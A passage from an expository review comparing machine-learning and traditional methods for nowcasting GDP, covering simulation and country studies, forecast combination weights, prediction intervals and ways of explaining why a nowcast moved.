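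| Hopp | United States | 1972–1983, 2005–2010, 2016–2021 | up to 28 | LSTM | 0.30–0.76 |
| Richardson and colleagues | New Zealand | 2009–early 2018 | 532–634 | Support vector regression | 0.82 |

The Dutch ratio is relative to a forecast of past average growth and the others are relative to autoregressive models, so the sizes of the ratios are not comparable. Richardson and colleagues used real-time vintages, while Kant and colleagues, Hopp, and Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn used revised data.

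### Simulated economies

Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn first tested the models on artificial data, where the true relationship is known. Up to five hidden monthly series determine GDP growth. The forecaster sees only 120 other indicators, which share common factors with the hidden series but also respond to three irrelevant factors and to noise. In one version of the economy, growth is a weighted sum of the hidden series. A second version adds their squares, and a third adds both the squares and products of two series, the kind of interaction that trees are meant to find.

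For each version and each length of history, from 40 to 200 quarters, they drew 500 datasets. They fitted the models to 70% of the quarters and tested them on the rest. These are average RMSFE ratios against an autoregression:

| Model | Linear: 40 quarters | 120 | 200 | Interactions: 40 quarters | 120 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-pass regression filter | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
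| Elastic net | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Lasso | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Bridge equation | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Dynamic factor model | 1.22 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Neural network | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The three-pass regression filter builds a factor from simple regressions. The forecaster first regresses growth on each indicator separately and keeps the slopes. Then, for each quarter, the forecaster regresses the indicators' readings on their slopes, and the coefficient is the factor's value for that quarter. If three indicators have slopes of 0.4, 0.3 and 0 and their readings in a slump are −2, −1.5 and 0, the factor is −5. Finally, the forecaster regresses growth on the factor.

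In the linear economy, the elastic net becomes more accurate than the filter once there are 120 quarters of data. This is the main evidence for the claim that linear machine learning can do better when GDP series are long. The elastic net was also at least as accurate as the lasso in every row, as one would expect when many indicators share a few factors.

Interactions did not help the random forest much, and even with 200 quarters it was no better than the lasso. The indicators track the hidden series only roughly, so products of indicators track the true interactions even less well. A real economy might well be nonlinear in a way that no method could learn from the available data.

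The simulations are weaker evidence for traditional models than the headline finding suggests. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn count the three-pass filter as traditional, but it weights indicators by their link with growth, as partial least squares does. If they had classed it as dimensionality reduction, the same results would have favoured that group. The bridge equation and the dynamic factor model, which did best on real data, did worse than an autoregression in short simulated samples.

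Two columns of the results also look odd. In the linear economy, the neural network's ratio is 1.01 with both 120 and 200 quarters of data, although it had the same preselected indicators as the bridge equation. Overfitting should lessen with more data, so the network probably wasn't training properly. The random forest's ratios match those of a linear support vector regression to two decimals in 24 of 27 cases. Such different methods are unlikely to agree so closely, so one of the columns may be an error.

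### Six real economies

For the country tests, Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn nowcast growth from the first quarter of 2018 to early 2024 and refitted every model each quarter. The table gives the RMSFE in percentage points, rounded to whole points as in their results:

| Country | Quarters before the test | Indicators | Autoregressive benchmark | Bridge | Factor model | Elastic net | Lasso | Random forest | LSTM |
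|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 50 | 90 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| France | 71 | 77 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| India | 67 | 15 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Mauritius | 15 | 13 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Türkiye | 51 | 55 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Vietnam | 26 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Before rounding, the factor model was the most accurate in China and India, the bridge equation in France and Vietnam, and a linear machine-learning method in Türkiye and Mauritius. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks were not the most accurate in any of these countries. The gaps were large in India, where the random forest's error was 7 points and the factor model's was 2, but in France and Vietnam the elastic net and the bridge equation had equal errors after rounding.

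The country results don't fit the explanation that linear machine learning does best with long GDP series and many indicators. Mauritius had the shortest history and the fewest indicators of the six countries. France had the longest history and 77 indicators, but the bridge equation did best there. No country had the 120 quarters of data at which the elastic net began to outperform the other methods in the simulations.

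The traditional models also had an advantage in how their indicators were chosen. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn gave every machine-learning method all the indicators but chose the traditional models' indicators by hand. They favoured series that correlated strongly with growth, started from the lasso's selection, and added and dropped series to find the set with the lowest RMSFE. They argue that there was no look-ahead because they estimated all coefficients on earlier quarters. But if the choice of indicators depended on errors or correlations from the test period, the bridge equation's results overstate its accuracy. The machine-learning methods had a smaller advantage of the same kind, because the reported results use the better of two ways to convert monthly data.

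A further doubt is that some of the errors reported for the pandemic conflict with those for the whole period. For 2020 to 2022, Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn report an error of 10 points for India's factor model. Even if its nowcasts for the other 13 quarters were perfect, its RMSFE for the whole period would be about 7 points, not 2. The bridge equation's figures conflict in the same way in India, Mauritius, Türkiye and Vietnam, while those for the elastic net, the lasso and the random forest are consistent. If the models were the same in both tests and the pandemic figures are right, the elastic net beat both the bridge equation and the factor model in India, and the count of four wins to two is wrong.

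The benchmark's errors for India have the opposite problem, since an error of 8 points overall but only 4 in the pandemic would mean that the benchmark missed growth by more than 9 points in the calmer quarters. The finding that no model beat the benchmark during the pandemic in India, Mauritius or Vietnam is therefore unreliable.

The results for China show how much accuracy depends on the choice of indicators. Cashin and colleagues fitted their models to data from 2007 to 2019 and tested them on 13 quarters from 2020. The lasso beat the other models only when combined with economic judgement and sign restrictions, which stop a rise in retail sales, for example, from lowering the growth estimate. Bridge equations with stepwise selection of indicators were nearly as accurate. Cashin and colleagues conclude that simple methods work well once the forecaster has found the strong signals. Well-chosen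 indicators may also explain the bridge equation's good results in the six-country study.

### The month of the quarter

Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn assumed that all three months of every indicator were available, so they tested the models only at the end of the quarter. Hopp made nowcasts at five stages, from the first month of the quarter to the second month after it, as did Kant and colleagues. The table compares the random forest and the dynamic factor model at each stage. Because the benchmarks differ, only the changes down each column can be compared between countries.

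| Date of the nowcast | Netherlands: forest | Netherlands: factor model | US, 1972–1983: forest | US, 1972–1983: factor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Second month | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Third month | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| One month after | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Two months after | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

In the Netherlands, the random forest was 7% more accurate than the factor model in the first month, a statistically significant difference, but new data hardly improved it. The factor model kept improving and was 10% more accurate than the forest by the end. In the United States, the forest was close to useless until the last stage, when it became more accurate than the factor model.

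The main reason for the difference is probably how the researchers handled the ragged edge. Kant and colleagues used the latest available month of each indicator, both to fit the models and to make the nowcasts. If trade figures arrive two months late, the forest is fitted to the relationship between growth and trade two months earlier. Hopp fitted the forest to complete quarters and then filled any gap with the indicator's average. If a tree splits on June production and the forecaster runs it in April, it therefore uses average production in place of the missing June figure and predicts ordinary growth.

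Hopp reports that the tree methods learned mostly from the latest months, so their predictions stayed near average growth until data for those months arrived. Training a separate model for each stage of data availability helped, particularly with boosting. Hopp's low ranking for trees may therefore be due more to filling gaps in the data with averages than to the tree methods themselves.

The French finance ministry's results also suggest that random forests are most useful early in the quarter. DG Trésor's *Improved GDP nowcasting using large datasets* (2020), which uses more than a thousand series, reports that random forests and dynamic factor models predicted GDP better than some traditional models at the beginning of a quarter. The IMF study found that the forest's error in France was about twice the bridge equation's at the end of the quarter. This later result limits the earlier claim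 for random forests but does not contradict it. The IMF and Dutch results are compatible as well, because the Dutch forest had also lost its lead by the third month.

### Calm quarters and crises

In the third month of the quarter, the Dutch forest, lasso and factor model had nearly identical ratios of 0.88, 0.87 and 0.88. Kant and colleagues also split the 108 test quarters by the state of the economy, and the models then look very different:

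| State of the economy | Quarters | Factor model | Lasso | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 22 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Moderate growth | 29 | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Expansion | 57 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.02 |

The linear methods did better in recessions, and the forest did better in the other 86 quarters. A forest cannot predict growth outside the range in its training data, which matters most in recessions. The overall ranking therefore depends on how much weight the crises get. In the Dutch data, the 12 quarters of the financial crisis account for about 45% of the benchmark's total squared error. A test that includes 2020 would give crises much more weight.

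Differences in test period explain a good part of the disagreement over forests. The Dutch test stops in 2018, the IMF test includes the pandemic, and Hopp chose three test periods because they were volatile. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn also tested the models on Türkiye from 2012 to 2017, when the economy was stable. The bridge equation came first in that period, followed by the random forest and the factor model, but the elastic net came first from 2018 onwards. They mention an earlier study of Türkiye that favoured the random forest and attribute the difference to its indicators and sample length, but their own results suggest that the choice of period matters too.

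Crises also decide the order at the top of Hopp's ranking. The table shows the RMSFE ratios, averaged over the five stages:

| Method | 1972–1983 | 2005–2010 | 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Ridge | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
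| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The LSTM's lead in the last period comes from nowcasts made in the second month of the quarter, when its ratio was 0.19 and the Bayesian model's was 0.61. Averaged over the other four stages, the Bayesian model was slightly better, with a ratio of 0.32 against the LSTM's 0.34. In the part of that period before 2020, the autoregressive benchmark was the most accurate of the 12 methods.

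Hopp's overall score also rewards models that revise their nowcasts little from month to month. In the last period the Bayesian model revised its nowcast by 0.52 points a month on average, and the LSTM by 0.30. On accuracy alone, the Bayesian model, which is linear, would have come first, with a score of about 0.06 against the LSTM's 0.15 (lower is better).

### Short histories

Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn blame short GDP series for the poor results of complex methods. Hopp's results fit this explanation. Both networks had 100 quarters of GDP to learn from before the first test period, 232 before the second and 276 before the third, and they improved relative to the benchmark from each period to the next. But the crises also became more severe, which makes an autoregressive benchmark easier to beat.

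The Dutch results fit less well, because Kant and colleagues began with only 24 quarters of history and their forest still had the best average nowcasts. A forest may need less history than a large network because it averages many trees. In the simulated linear economy, a longer history widened the elastic net's lead over the forest. More data help a method only if it can represent the true relationship, which a linear method can do in that economy.

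### Vintages and benchmarks

Richardson and colleagues ran the test closest to a central bank's working conditions. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had saved its databases every quarter, which gave them 37 vintages. Most of a quarter's indicators were available in each, and the GDP figure followed three or four weeks later. They compared the models with an autoregression and with the combined nowcast from the bank's own suite of statistical models:

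| Model | RMSFE (points) | Ratio to autoregression | Ratio to the bank's suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 0.445 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Neural network | 0.446 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Lasso | 0.454 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Boosted trees | 0.469 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Elastic net | 0.488 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Factor model | 0.517 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Ridge | 0.565 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.608 | 1.12 | 1.29 |

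The neural network's lead is 18% over the autoregression and 5% over the models that the bank already had. None of the leads over the autoregression is significant for squared errors (the lowest p-value is 0.15), but support vector regression and the neural network are significantly better for absolute errors at the 5% level. The journal version, *Nowcasting GDP using machine-learning algorithms* (Richardson, van Florenstein Mulder and Vehbi, 2021), again uses real-time vintages with about 600 predictors and reports that machine learning brought significant improvements.

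The same model name can also refer to quite different benchmarks. The Bayesian vector autoregression ranked last in New Zealand and second in the United States. The New Zealand version forecast inflation, interest rates and the exchange rate as well as GDP, while Hopp's US version combined monthly and quarterly data to nowcast GDP. The New Zealand factor model was an ordinary regression on principal components, whereas Kant and colleagues averaged 126 versions of a dynamic factor model developed at the Dutch central bank, so they compared their random forest with a stronger benchmark.

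The use of revised data could explain some of the disagreement, but there is little evidence for this. Kant and colleagues expect revisions to have little effect on the ranking, because their methods average out noise across many series. They cite a German study in which using real-time data made no clear difference to a factor model's errors. In the United States, Németh and Hadházi's LSTM did worse than their factor model on real-time data that included the pandemic, while Hopp's LSTM did much better than the factor model on revised data. The two tests also used different indicators and trained the networks differently, so revisions may not be the reason for the different results.

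### Unequal effort in tuning

Ridge did worse than an autoregression in New Zealand, and Kant and colleagues left it out of their results because it did worse than the lasso. Babii and colleagues had found that ridge did better than the lasso for US GDP. In New Zealand at least, the penalty is a likely cause. Richardson and colleagues set it to 0.1 without tuning. With about 600 standardised indicators and at most 92 quarters, the average principal component has a variance of about 6.5. Ridge multiplies its coefficient by 6.5/(6.5 + 0.1), or 0.98, which is almost no shrinkage. If the penalty applies to the sum of squared errors, as in their formula, the shrinkage is even smaller. Their result is therefore evidence against a weak penalty, but little evidence about how ridge would do with a suitable one.

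They had tried cross-validation first, but it gave worse nowcasts than standard settings, which is not surprising with 56 quarters of data at the start. For one minor method, which averages growth in the most similar past quarters, they chose the number of quarters that gave the lowest error in the test itself, which introduces look-ahead bias.

The IMF study tuned every machine-learning method by a search, but the searches differed greatly in size. It chose the elastic net's settings from 3,150 combinations, the boosted trees' from 18, and the LSTM's from five random trials. Those five trials covered very little of the LSTM's search space, which allowed up to three layers, eight possible sizes for each layer and a range of learning rates. Richardson and colleagues averaged 50 networks at each vintage to reduce the effect of random starting values.

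Researchers also tend to know some methods better than others. Hopp wrote the LSTM software used in the US comparison and had published two earlier papers on it, but also co-wrote the software for the factor model. A method's developer is more likely to notice when it isn't working, which can improve its results even if the developer doesn't intend to favour it.

In the US test, too, some models were refitted more often than others. Hopp re-estimated the autoregressive models, including the Bayesian one, as new data came in, but fitted the others only once before each test period. By the end of 1983, the forest and the networks were still using relationships estimated on data up to 1971. Hopp considers the autoregressive models' advantage small because the training periods are long. But the first test period is nearly half as long as the history before it, and it includes two oil shocks.

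### Different indicators

The studies use from 13 to more than 600 series, and adding series does not always improve results. Hopp's factor model did better in the two later periods when it used only the indicators available for the first. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn repeated their test for Mauritius up to mid-2023 with the wider set of indicators used by the IMF's country team. The ranking hardly changed, with the lasso first, the bridge equation second and the elastic net third.

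Unconventional data might make more of a difference. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn used only standard macroeconomic series, but note that satellite data could give different results, and cite a 2024 study of Bolivia in which machine learning did well with satellite images. In the Gulf states, nowcasting is difficult because swings in the oil market spill over into the rest of the economy. Polo, Rollinson and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcasting GCC GDP*, therefore built separate machine-learning models of non-oil GDP for each country, using data on oil, trade and financial conditions, including indicators from other countries. They selected the indicators in several rounds, using Shapley values to measure how much each contributed. If indicators differ this much between countries, a ranking of methods from one country may not hold in another, even when the models are the same.

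### Separating the ingredients of machine learning

Most comparisons change several things at once. Replacing a factor model with a support vector regression introduces a nonlinear function, a different penalty, a different way of choosing settings and a different loss function. A lower error doesn't show which of these helped. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* describes an experiment that separates them. The researchers built many models that differ in only some of these features and used them to forecast five monthly US series at five horizons over almost 40 years. For each forecast they calculated

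R² = 1 − (squared error)/(variance of the target).

They then regressed this measure on the features of the model, comparing only forecasts of the same series for the same date and horizon. For example, if a linear factor model has an average R² of 0.10 and an otherwise identical nonlinear model has 0.15, nonlinearity has added 0.05. Averaging over many such pairs makes the result depend less on any one model.

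Nonlinearity improved forecasts of all five series, especially at long horizons. It helped most when economic uncertainty was high, when credit was tight and after housing bubbles burst. This fits the Dutch results, where the random forest beat the factor model at every stage from two quarters ahead to the second month of the target quarter. Once most of a quarter's data are in, nowcasting is closer to adding up known parts of GDP, which a linear model does well, so nonlinear methods have least to offer then. The IMF study tested the models only at that point.

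The penalised regressions (ridge, the lasso and the elastic net) handled many indicators no better than a factor model did. The six-country results are consistent with this, but in New Zealand the lasso beat the factor model by 12%, so the finding may not hold for every dataset.

Ordinary cross-validation was among the best ways to choose settings, even though it ignores the order of the months. The researchers had decades of monthly data, which may be why cross-validation worked for them but not for Richardson and colleagues. The loss function used by support vector regression made forecasts worse, but its nonlinear function improved them by more, so the method still did well overall. This probably also explains why it ranked first in New Zealand.

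The practical recommendation is to compress the indicators into principal components and feed these to a nonlinear method. Soybilgen and Yazgan (2021) took a similar approach to nowcasting. They extracted dynamic factors from ten groups of US series, which also handled the ragged edge, and fed the factors to random forests and boosted trees. From 2000 to 2018, the tree models usually beat linear factor models. Hopp's trees, which used raw indicators with gaps filled by averages, were among the worst methods for the US. However, Soybilgen and Yazgan's test ended before the pandemic, so it included no quarter as extreme as those of 2020.

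## Using the models: combinations, judgement and the live record

Nearly all of these comparisons rerun models on past quarters. The Czech National Bank has instead compared a model with its own economists in real time. Since 2023, a random forest of 1,000 trees has nowcast quarterly GDP on the same day and from the same data as the economists. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) puts the forest's average error at 0.22 percentage points and the economists' at 0.21.

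The forest ran without human intervention, while the economists combined all the bank's models with their own judgement. The data include weekly figures on electricity consumption and truck traffic. The governor presented the result in a lecture at Kyoto University, the Czech National Bank's *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*, and predicted that the machine would soon be better. The bank has also written about the comparison in a blog post, *How accurate are AI models at nowcasting GDP?*

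### What 15 quarters can show

Each average covers at most 15 errors, one for each quarter from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. If the gap between the forest's absolute error and the economists' has a standard deviation of 0.10 points across quarters, the average gap of 0.01 has a standard error of 0.10/√15 = 0.026 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.07. The forest could be somewhat more accurate than the economists, or its error could be a third larger than theirs. The record is good evidence that neither is far ahead, but it can't show that they are equally accurate.

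The record also starts after the pandemic, so it includes no quarter like those of 2020. Economists can allow for a lockdown before it shows up in any data. A random forest's nowcast changes only once the data do, and even then it can't fall outside the range of past growth. The comparison doesn't measure what judgement adds either, because the economists used models too. If the forest was one of those models, their nowcast was already partly based on the forest's.

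An earlier paper, *Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting* (Gawthorpe, 2021), reports that a random forest's one-step-ahead forecasts were clearly more accurate than those of the Czech finance ministry and the central bank. But official forecasts come out on fixed dates, and a researcher who tests a model afterwards may give it data that the officials didn't have. The live comparison rules out this advantage, which may be one reason the forest's lead disappeared.

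Most nowcasts in regular use still come from linear models. The European Central Bank lists bridge equations, dynamic factor models, vector autoregressions and MIDAS among the models central banks use most. The New York Fed uses a dynamic factor model, as does one of the newest public systems, which University College London launched in June 2026. According to UCL MacroMonitor's *Real-time UK GDP & Inflation Nowcasts* (2026), the system uses a Bayesian version, updates its GDP nowcast every Monday, shows how new data changed the nowcast and compares past forecasts with outcomes. In a few years it should provide a second public record like GDPNow's.

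### Why averaging helps

A forecaster with several good models doesn't have to pick one. If models A and B have no bias, their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average nowcast has variance

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4.

If two models each have an RMSFE of 0.50, the average of their nowcasts has an RMSFE of 0.45 when the correlation between their errors is 0.6, and 0.49 when it is 0.9. Averaging cancels only the errors that the models don't share, as with the trees in a random forest, so a second model that is nearly a copy of the first is of little use.

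The same formula applies to combining a model's nowcasts with those of economists. If the Czech forest's errors and the economists' had a correlation of 0.7, the average of their nowcasts would have an error of about 0.20 points, lower than either alone. With a correlation of 0.95, the error would be about 0.21, no better than the economists alone. For a bank deciding whether to keep the forest, this correlation matters more than the 0.01-point difference between the forest's error and the economists'.

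### Choosing the weights

Equal weights ignore the models' past accuracy. The simplest way to use it is to make each weight proportional to 1/RMSFE or 1/MSFE. Suppose model A has an RMSFE of 0.40, model B one of 0.50, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5:

| Weights | A | B | RMSFE of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.391 |
| Proportional to 1/RMSFE | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.385 |
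| Proportional to 1/MSFE | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.381 |
| Best possible | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.378 |

The best weights improve on equal ones by only 0.013 points, and the forecaster doesn't know what they are. Over 20 quarters, the worse model, B, has roughly a one in seven chance of having the better record. This is why equal weights are hard to beat with a short history. But they fail if one model is much worse than the other. With a correlation of 0.8, adding B to A at equal weights raises the RMSFE from 0.40 to 0.43, and the best weight for B is zero.

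Exponential weights react more strongly. Each model's weight is proportional to

e^(−ηL),

where L is the model's cumulative loss, usually the sum of its squared errors, and η is the learning rate. If the losses are 1 and 3 and η is 0.5, the two terms are e^(−0.5) = 0.61 and e^(−1.5) = 0.22, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the models nowcast growth of 0.6% and 0.2%, the combined nowcast is 0.49%, compared with 0.40% at equal weights.

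Suppose the first model's loss then rises by 4 in the next quarter, and the second's by 1. The losses are now 5 and 4, so the weights change to 0.38 and 0.62.

The weights depend only on the difference between the models' losses, so they change with the units. Measuring growth at an annual rate makes every error about four times as large and every squared error about 16 times as large. Losses of 1 and 3 become 16 and 48, and the weight on the model with the larger loss falls to nearly zero. Weights proportional to 1/MSFE would stay the same. Errors also grow after a crash, so a learning rate that works in calm quarters can then put nearly all the weight on one model.

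### The Singapore combinations

Attolico tested all three kinds of weights on Singapore's GDP growth, using about seventy variables with data from 1990. Of nine machine-learning models, the combinations include the six that the model confidence set kept: ridge, the lasso, the elastic net, principal component regression, partial least squares and the GRU. The 26 test quarters run from the start of 2017 to mid-2023. These are the RMSFE ratios against a random walk:

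| Nowcast | Whole period | 2017–2019 | 2020 | 2021–2023 | Without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.247 | 0.219 | 0.172 | 0.524 | 0.387 |
| Inverse-error weights | 0.229 | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.540 | 0.393 |
| Exponential weights | 0.195 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 0.515 | 0.370 |
| Best single model, picked afterwards | 0.247 | 0.215 | 0.088 | 0.449 | 0.342 |

In percentage points, the RMSFE was 1.29 for equal weights and 1.02 for exponential weights, compared with about 5.2 for the random walk.

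Averaging the six models' nowcasts with equal weights gave an MSFE of 1.66, which matched the elastic net, the most accurate single model over the whole period. The six models' own MSFEs averaged 3.07, so averaging removed nearly half of the squared error. The reduction came from disagreement between the models, because the squared error of an average nowcast always equals the models' average squared error minus the average squared distance between their nowcasts and the average nowcast.

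The best model also changed over time, from the lasso before 2020 to principal component regression in 2020 and the GRU afterwards. With 2020 excluded, the GRU was more accurate than any combination, and the error of the equally weighted combination was 13% larger than the GRU's. With 2020 included, the GRU's error was 80% larger than that of the equally weighted combination. Equal weighting was therefore somewhat less accurate in calm quarters, but it protected forecasters against relying on a model that failed in the crash.

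### Look-ahead in the weights

Exponential weights seem to have done far better than equal ones in 2020. The reported weights for that year cast doubt on this:

| Quarter of 2020 | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net | Principal components | Partial least squares | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.335 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.051 | 0.491 |
| Second | 0.000 | 0.168 | 0.229 | 0.025 | 0.578 | 0.000 |
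| Third | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.994 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fourth | 0.084 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.574 | 0.084 | 0.084 |

The lasso and the GRU together had 83% of the weight in the first quarter of 2020 and none in the second, when they missed the crash. A forecaster in June 2020 couldn't have known that they would miss it. The weights are also unequal in the first test quarter, with 0.310 on the lasso and 0.087 on ridge, although the models had no test errors yet.

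Weights proportional to 1/RMSFE over 2017–2019 are 0.196 for the lasso and 0.194 for the GRU. These match the inverse-error weights reported for the last quarter of 2019, so the reported weights were calculated using that quarter's errors. The weights reported one quarter earlier were 0.200 for the lasso and 0.226 for the GRU.

Unless the errors of the lasso and the GRU happened to cancel, the exponential combination could only have been as accurate as it was in 2020 if it used weights based on the outcome it was nowcasting. Using each set of weights only for the next quarter's nowcast would have been harmless, but the lasso and the GRU would then have had 83% of the weight in the nowcast for the second quarter of 2020. Their RMSFEs over that year were more than eight times as large as the combination's.

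With properly lagged weights, the exponential combination would probably have done worse than equal weights in the crash, because equal weights gave the two failing models only a third of the weight. The exponential weights would then have moved to partial least squares for the third quarter, when principal component regression was best. The reported advantage of 1.02 over 1.29 is therefore not evidence that exponential weights adapt well to a crisis.

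The equal-weight average has no such problem with its weights, but the choice of its six models may involve some hindsight. The same six appear from the first test quarter onwards, which suggests the selection used errors from the whole test.

The significance tests are also inconclusive. Attolico reports that every combination beats the random walk, with test statistics equivalent to t-values of about 5. But about three quarters of the random walk's squared error comes from 2020. Because the advantage is so concentrated in those four quarters, an ordinary t-value for the equal-weight average could not exceed about 3. The autocorrelation correction must have made the standard error much smaller, and such a large reduction is doubtful in so short a sample.

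### Keeping a record of judgement

Judgement is most useful when the forecaster knows something the indicators don't yet show. Suppose the models nowcast growth of 0.4%, but the country's largest car maker has just closed its factories for three weeks, and the economists lower the nowcast to 0.1%. If growth turns out to be 0.2%, the adjustment will have reduced the error from 0.2 percentage points to 0.1.

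A bank can find out whether such adjustments help on average only if it stores the nowcasts from both before and after adjustment. It can then compare the two series with the same tests it would use for two competing models. The Czech National Bank does something similar with its longer-term forecasts. *Assessment of the fulfilment of the 2024 forecasts* (Moučka, Pokorný and Vivodíková, 2026) describes regular reviews of both the bank's core model and its experts' interventions outside the model. The bank uses the results to adjust both.

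### Intervals and their coverage

A nowcast of 0.2% is more informative if the usual error is 0.1 percentage points than if it is 0.5. A prediction interval gives a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. If errors are normally distributed with no bias and an RMSFE of 0.3 points, the 95% interval is the nowcast plus or minus 0.59 points, or about −0.4% to 0.8% for a nowcast of 0.2%.

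Growth isn't normally distributed, so forecasters often calculate intervals by resampling past data instead of assuming a normal distribution. Attolico calculated 95% intervals for each model with a block bootstrap, which draws runs of neighbouring quarters to keep the quarters of a recession together. But a bootstrap on data without a crash cannot produce errors as large as those in a crash.

The coverage of an interval is the share of quarters in which the outcome fell inside it. Over 26 quarters, a correct 95% interval should miss about once. Four or more misses would suggest that the interval is too narrow, since a correct one has only a 4% chance of missing that often if the misses are independent. But an interval with a true coverage of 85% has a 44% chance of missing three times or fewer, so a short test often won't reveal that an interval is too narrow. Coverage can also be right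 on average even if the interval is too wide in calm quarters and too narrow in crises.

A forest can provide a distribution from the weights it puts on past growth rates. In the earlier example with three trees, the nowcast was −0.95%, but the two quarters of positive growth had a combined weight of one third, which implies a one in three chance that output is growing. Blaha (2026) uses a method of this kind, a quantile regression forest, to forecast Czech inflation. It then uses weights that change over time to turn the distribution into a single forecast, which was more accurate than the distribution's mean or median.

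Forecasters can also report the spread of many models' nowcasts. *Nowcasting Real GDP Growth in The Bahamas* (Saboin, Guerrero and Mazzocca, 2026) uses eleven estimators and many combinations of variables, drawn from over three hundred series that include satellite images of lights at night. The spread shows how much the nowcast depends on the forecaster's modelling choices. It is not a prediction interval, because all the models can be wrong in the same direction. In early 2020, for example, models without timely data would have agreed closely on ordinary growth.

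### Explaining why a nowcast moved

A committee that hears the nowcast has fallen by 0.3 points will ask which data caused it. The answer is easier to give for some model families than for others:

| Family | Common measure | Shows direction? | Explains a single nowcast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised regression | Coefficients | yes | yes |
| Principal component regression | Coefficients and component loadings | yes | yes |
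| Partial least squares | Variable importance in projection | no | no |
| Random forests and boosted trees | Impurity or permutation importance | no | no |
| Neural networks | Integrated gradients | yes | yes |

In a penalised regression, each indicator's contribution is its coefficient times its change. With coefficients of 0.07 on a survey and 0.09 on production, a fall of 1 in the survey and 2 in production lowers the nowcast by 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25 points.

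For principal component regression, the forecaster finds an indicator's own coefficient by multiplying each component's coefficient by the indicator's weight in that component and adding up the results. If the component coefficients are 0.3 and −0.1 and the weights are 0.5 and 0.2, the indicator's coefficient is 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. Partial least squares also has such coefficients, but Attolico uses a score that measures how much an indicator contributes to the components that matter for growth. A score above 1 means an indicator matters more than average. With one component, the score is the indicator's weight times the square root of the number of indicators, so three indicators with weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 have scores of 1.39, 1.04 and 0.

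Impurity importance adds up how much each indicator's splits reduce the squared error in a tree. In the tree with eight invented quarters, the split on production reduced it by 3.12 and the split on lending by 4.62, so lending has 60% of the importance. Permutation importance shuffles one indicator's values between quarters and measures how much the model's error rises. It can be misleading when indicators move together. If production and the survey carry similar information, shuffling either one raises the error only a little because the forest still has the other, so both look unimportant.

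Integrated gradients start from a baseline, such as average values of all the indicators, and move in a straight line to the current values. At each point they measure how sensitive the nowcast is to each indicator, and then multiply the average sensitivity by the indicator's total change. The earlier one-unit network had the equation

nowcast = 0.77 − 1.42 × max(0, −production − lending − 0.8).

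The baseline is zero growth in both indicators, and the current values are −1.5% for production and −1.0% for lending. The unit is inactive for the first 32% of the path from the baseline to the current values and active for the rest, so the average sensitivity to each indicator is 1.42 × 0.68 = 0.97. Production contributes −1.5 × 0.97 = −1.45 points and lending −0.97. Together they account for the whole fall in the nowcast, from 0.77% to −1.64%. A different baseline would give different contributions.

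Attolico also calculates confidence intervals for these measures by refitting the models to resampled blocks of quarters. The intervals are useful because an indicator's rank can depend on a few quarters, as the lasso's choice between nearly identical indicators showed.

Dynamic factor models have the advantage that they can explain how each data release changes the nowcast. *Nowcasting Czech GDP in Real Time* splits each change in the nowcast into contributions from the news in newly published data, meaning the part of the data that the Kalman filter did not predict.

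Combinations with changing weights are harder to explain than those with equal weights, where an indicator's contribution is its average contribution across the models. If two models keep their nowcasts at 0.6% and 0.2% while the weights move from 0.50 each to 0.73 and 0.27, the combined nowcast rises from 0.40% to 0.49% although no indicator has changed.

### What a gain of 0.1 points is worth

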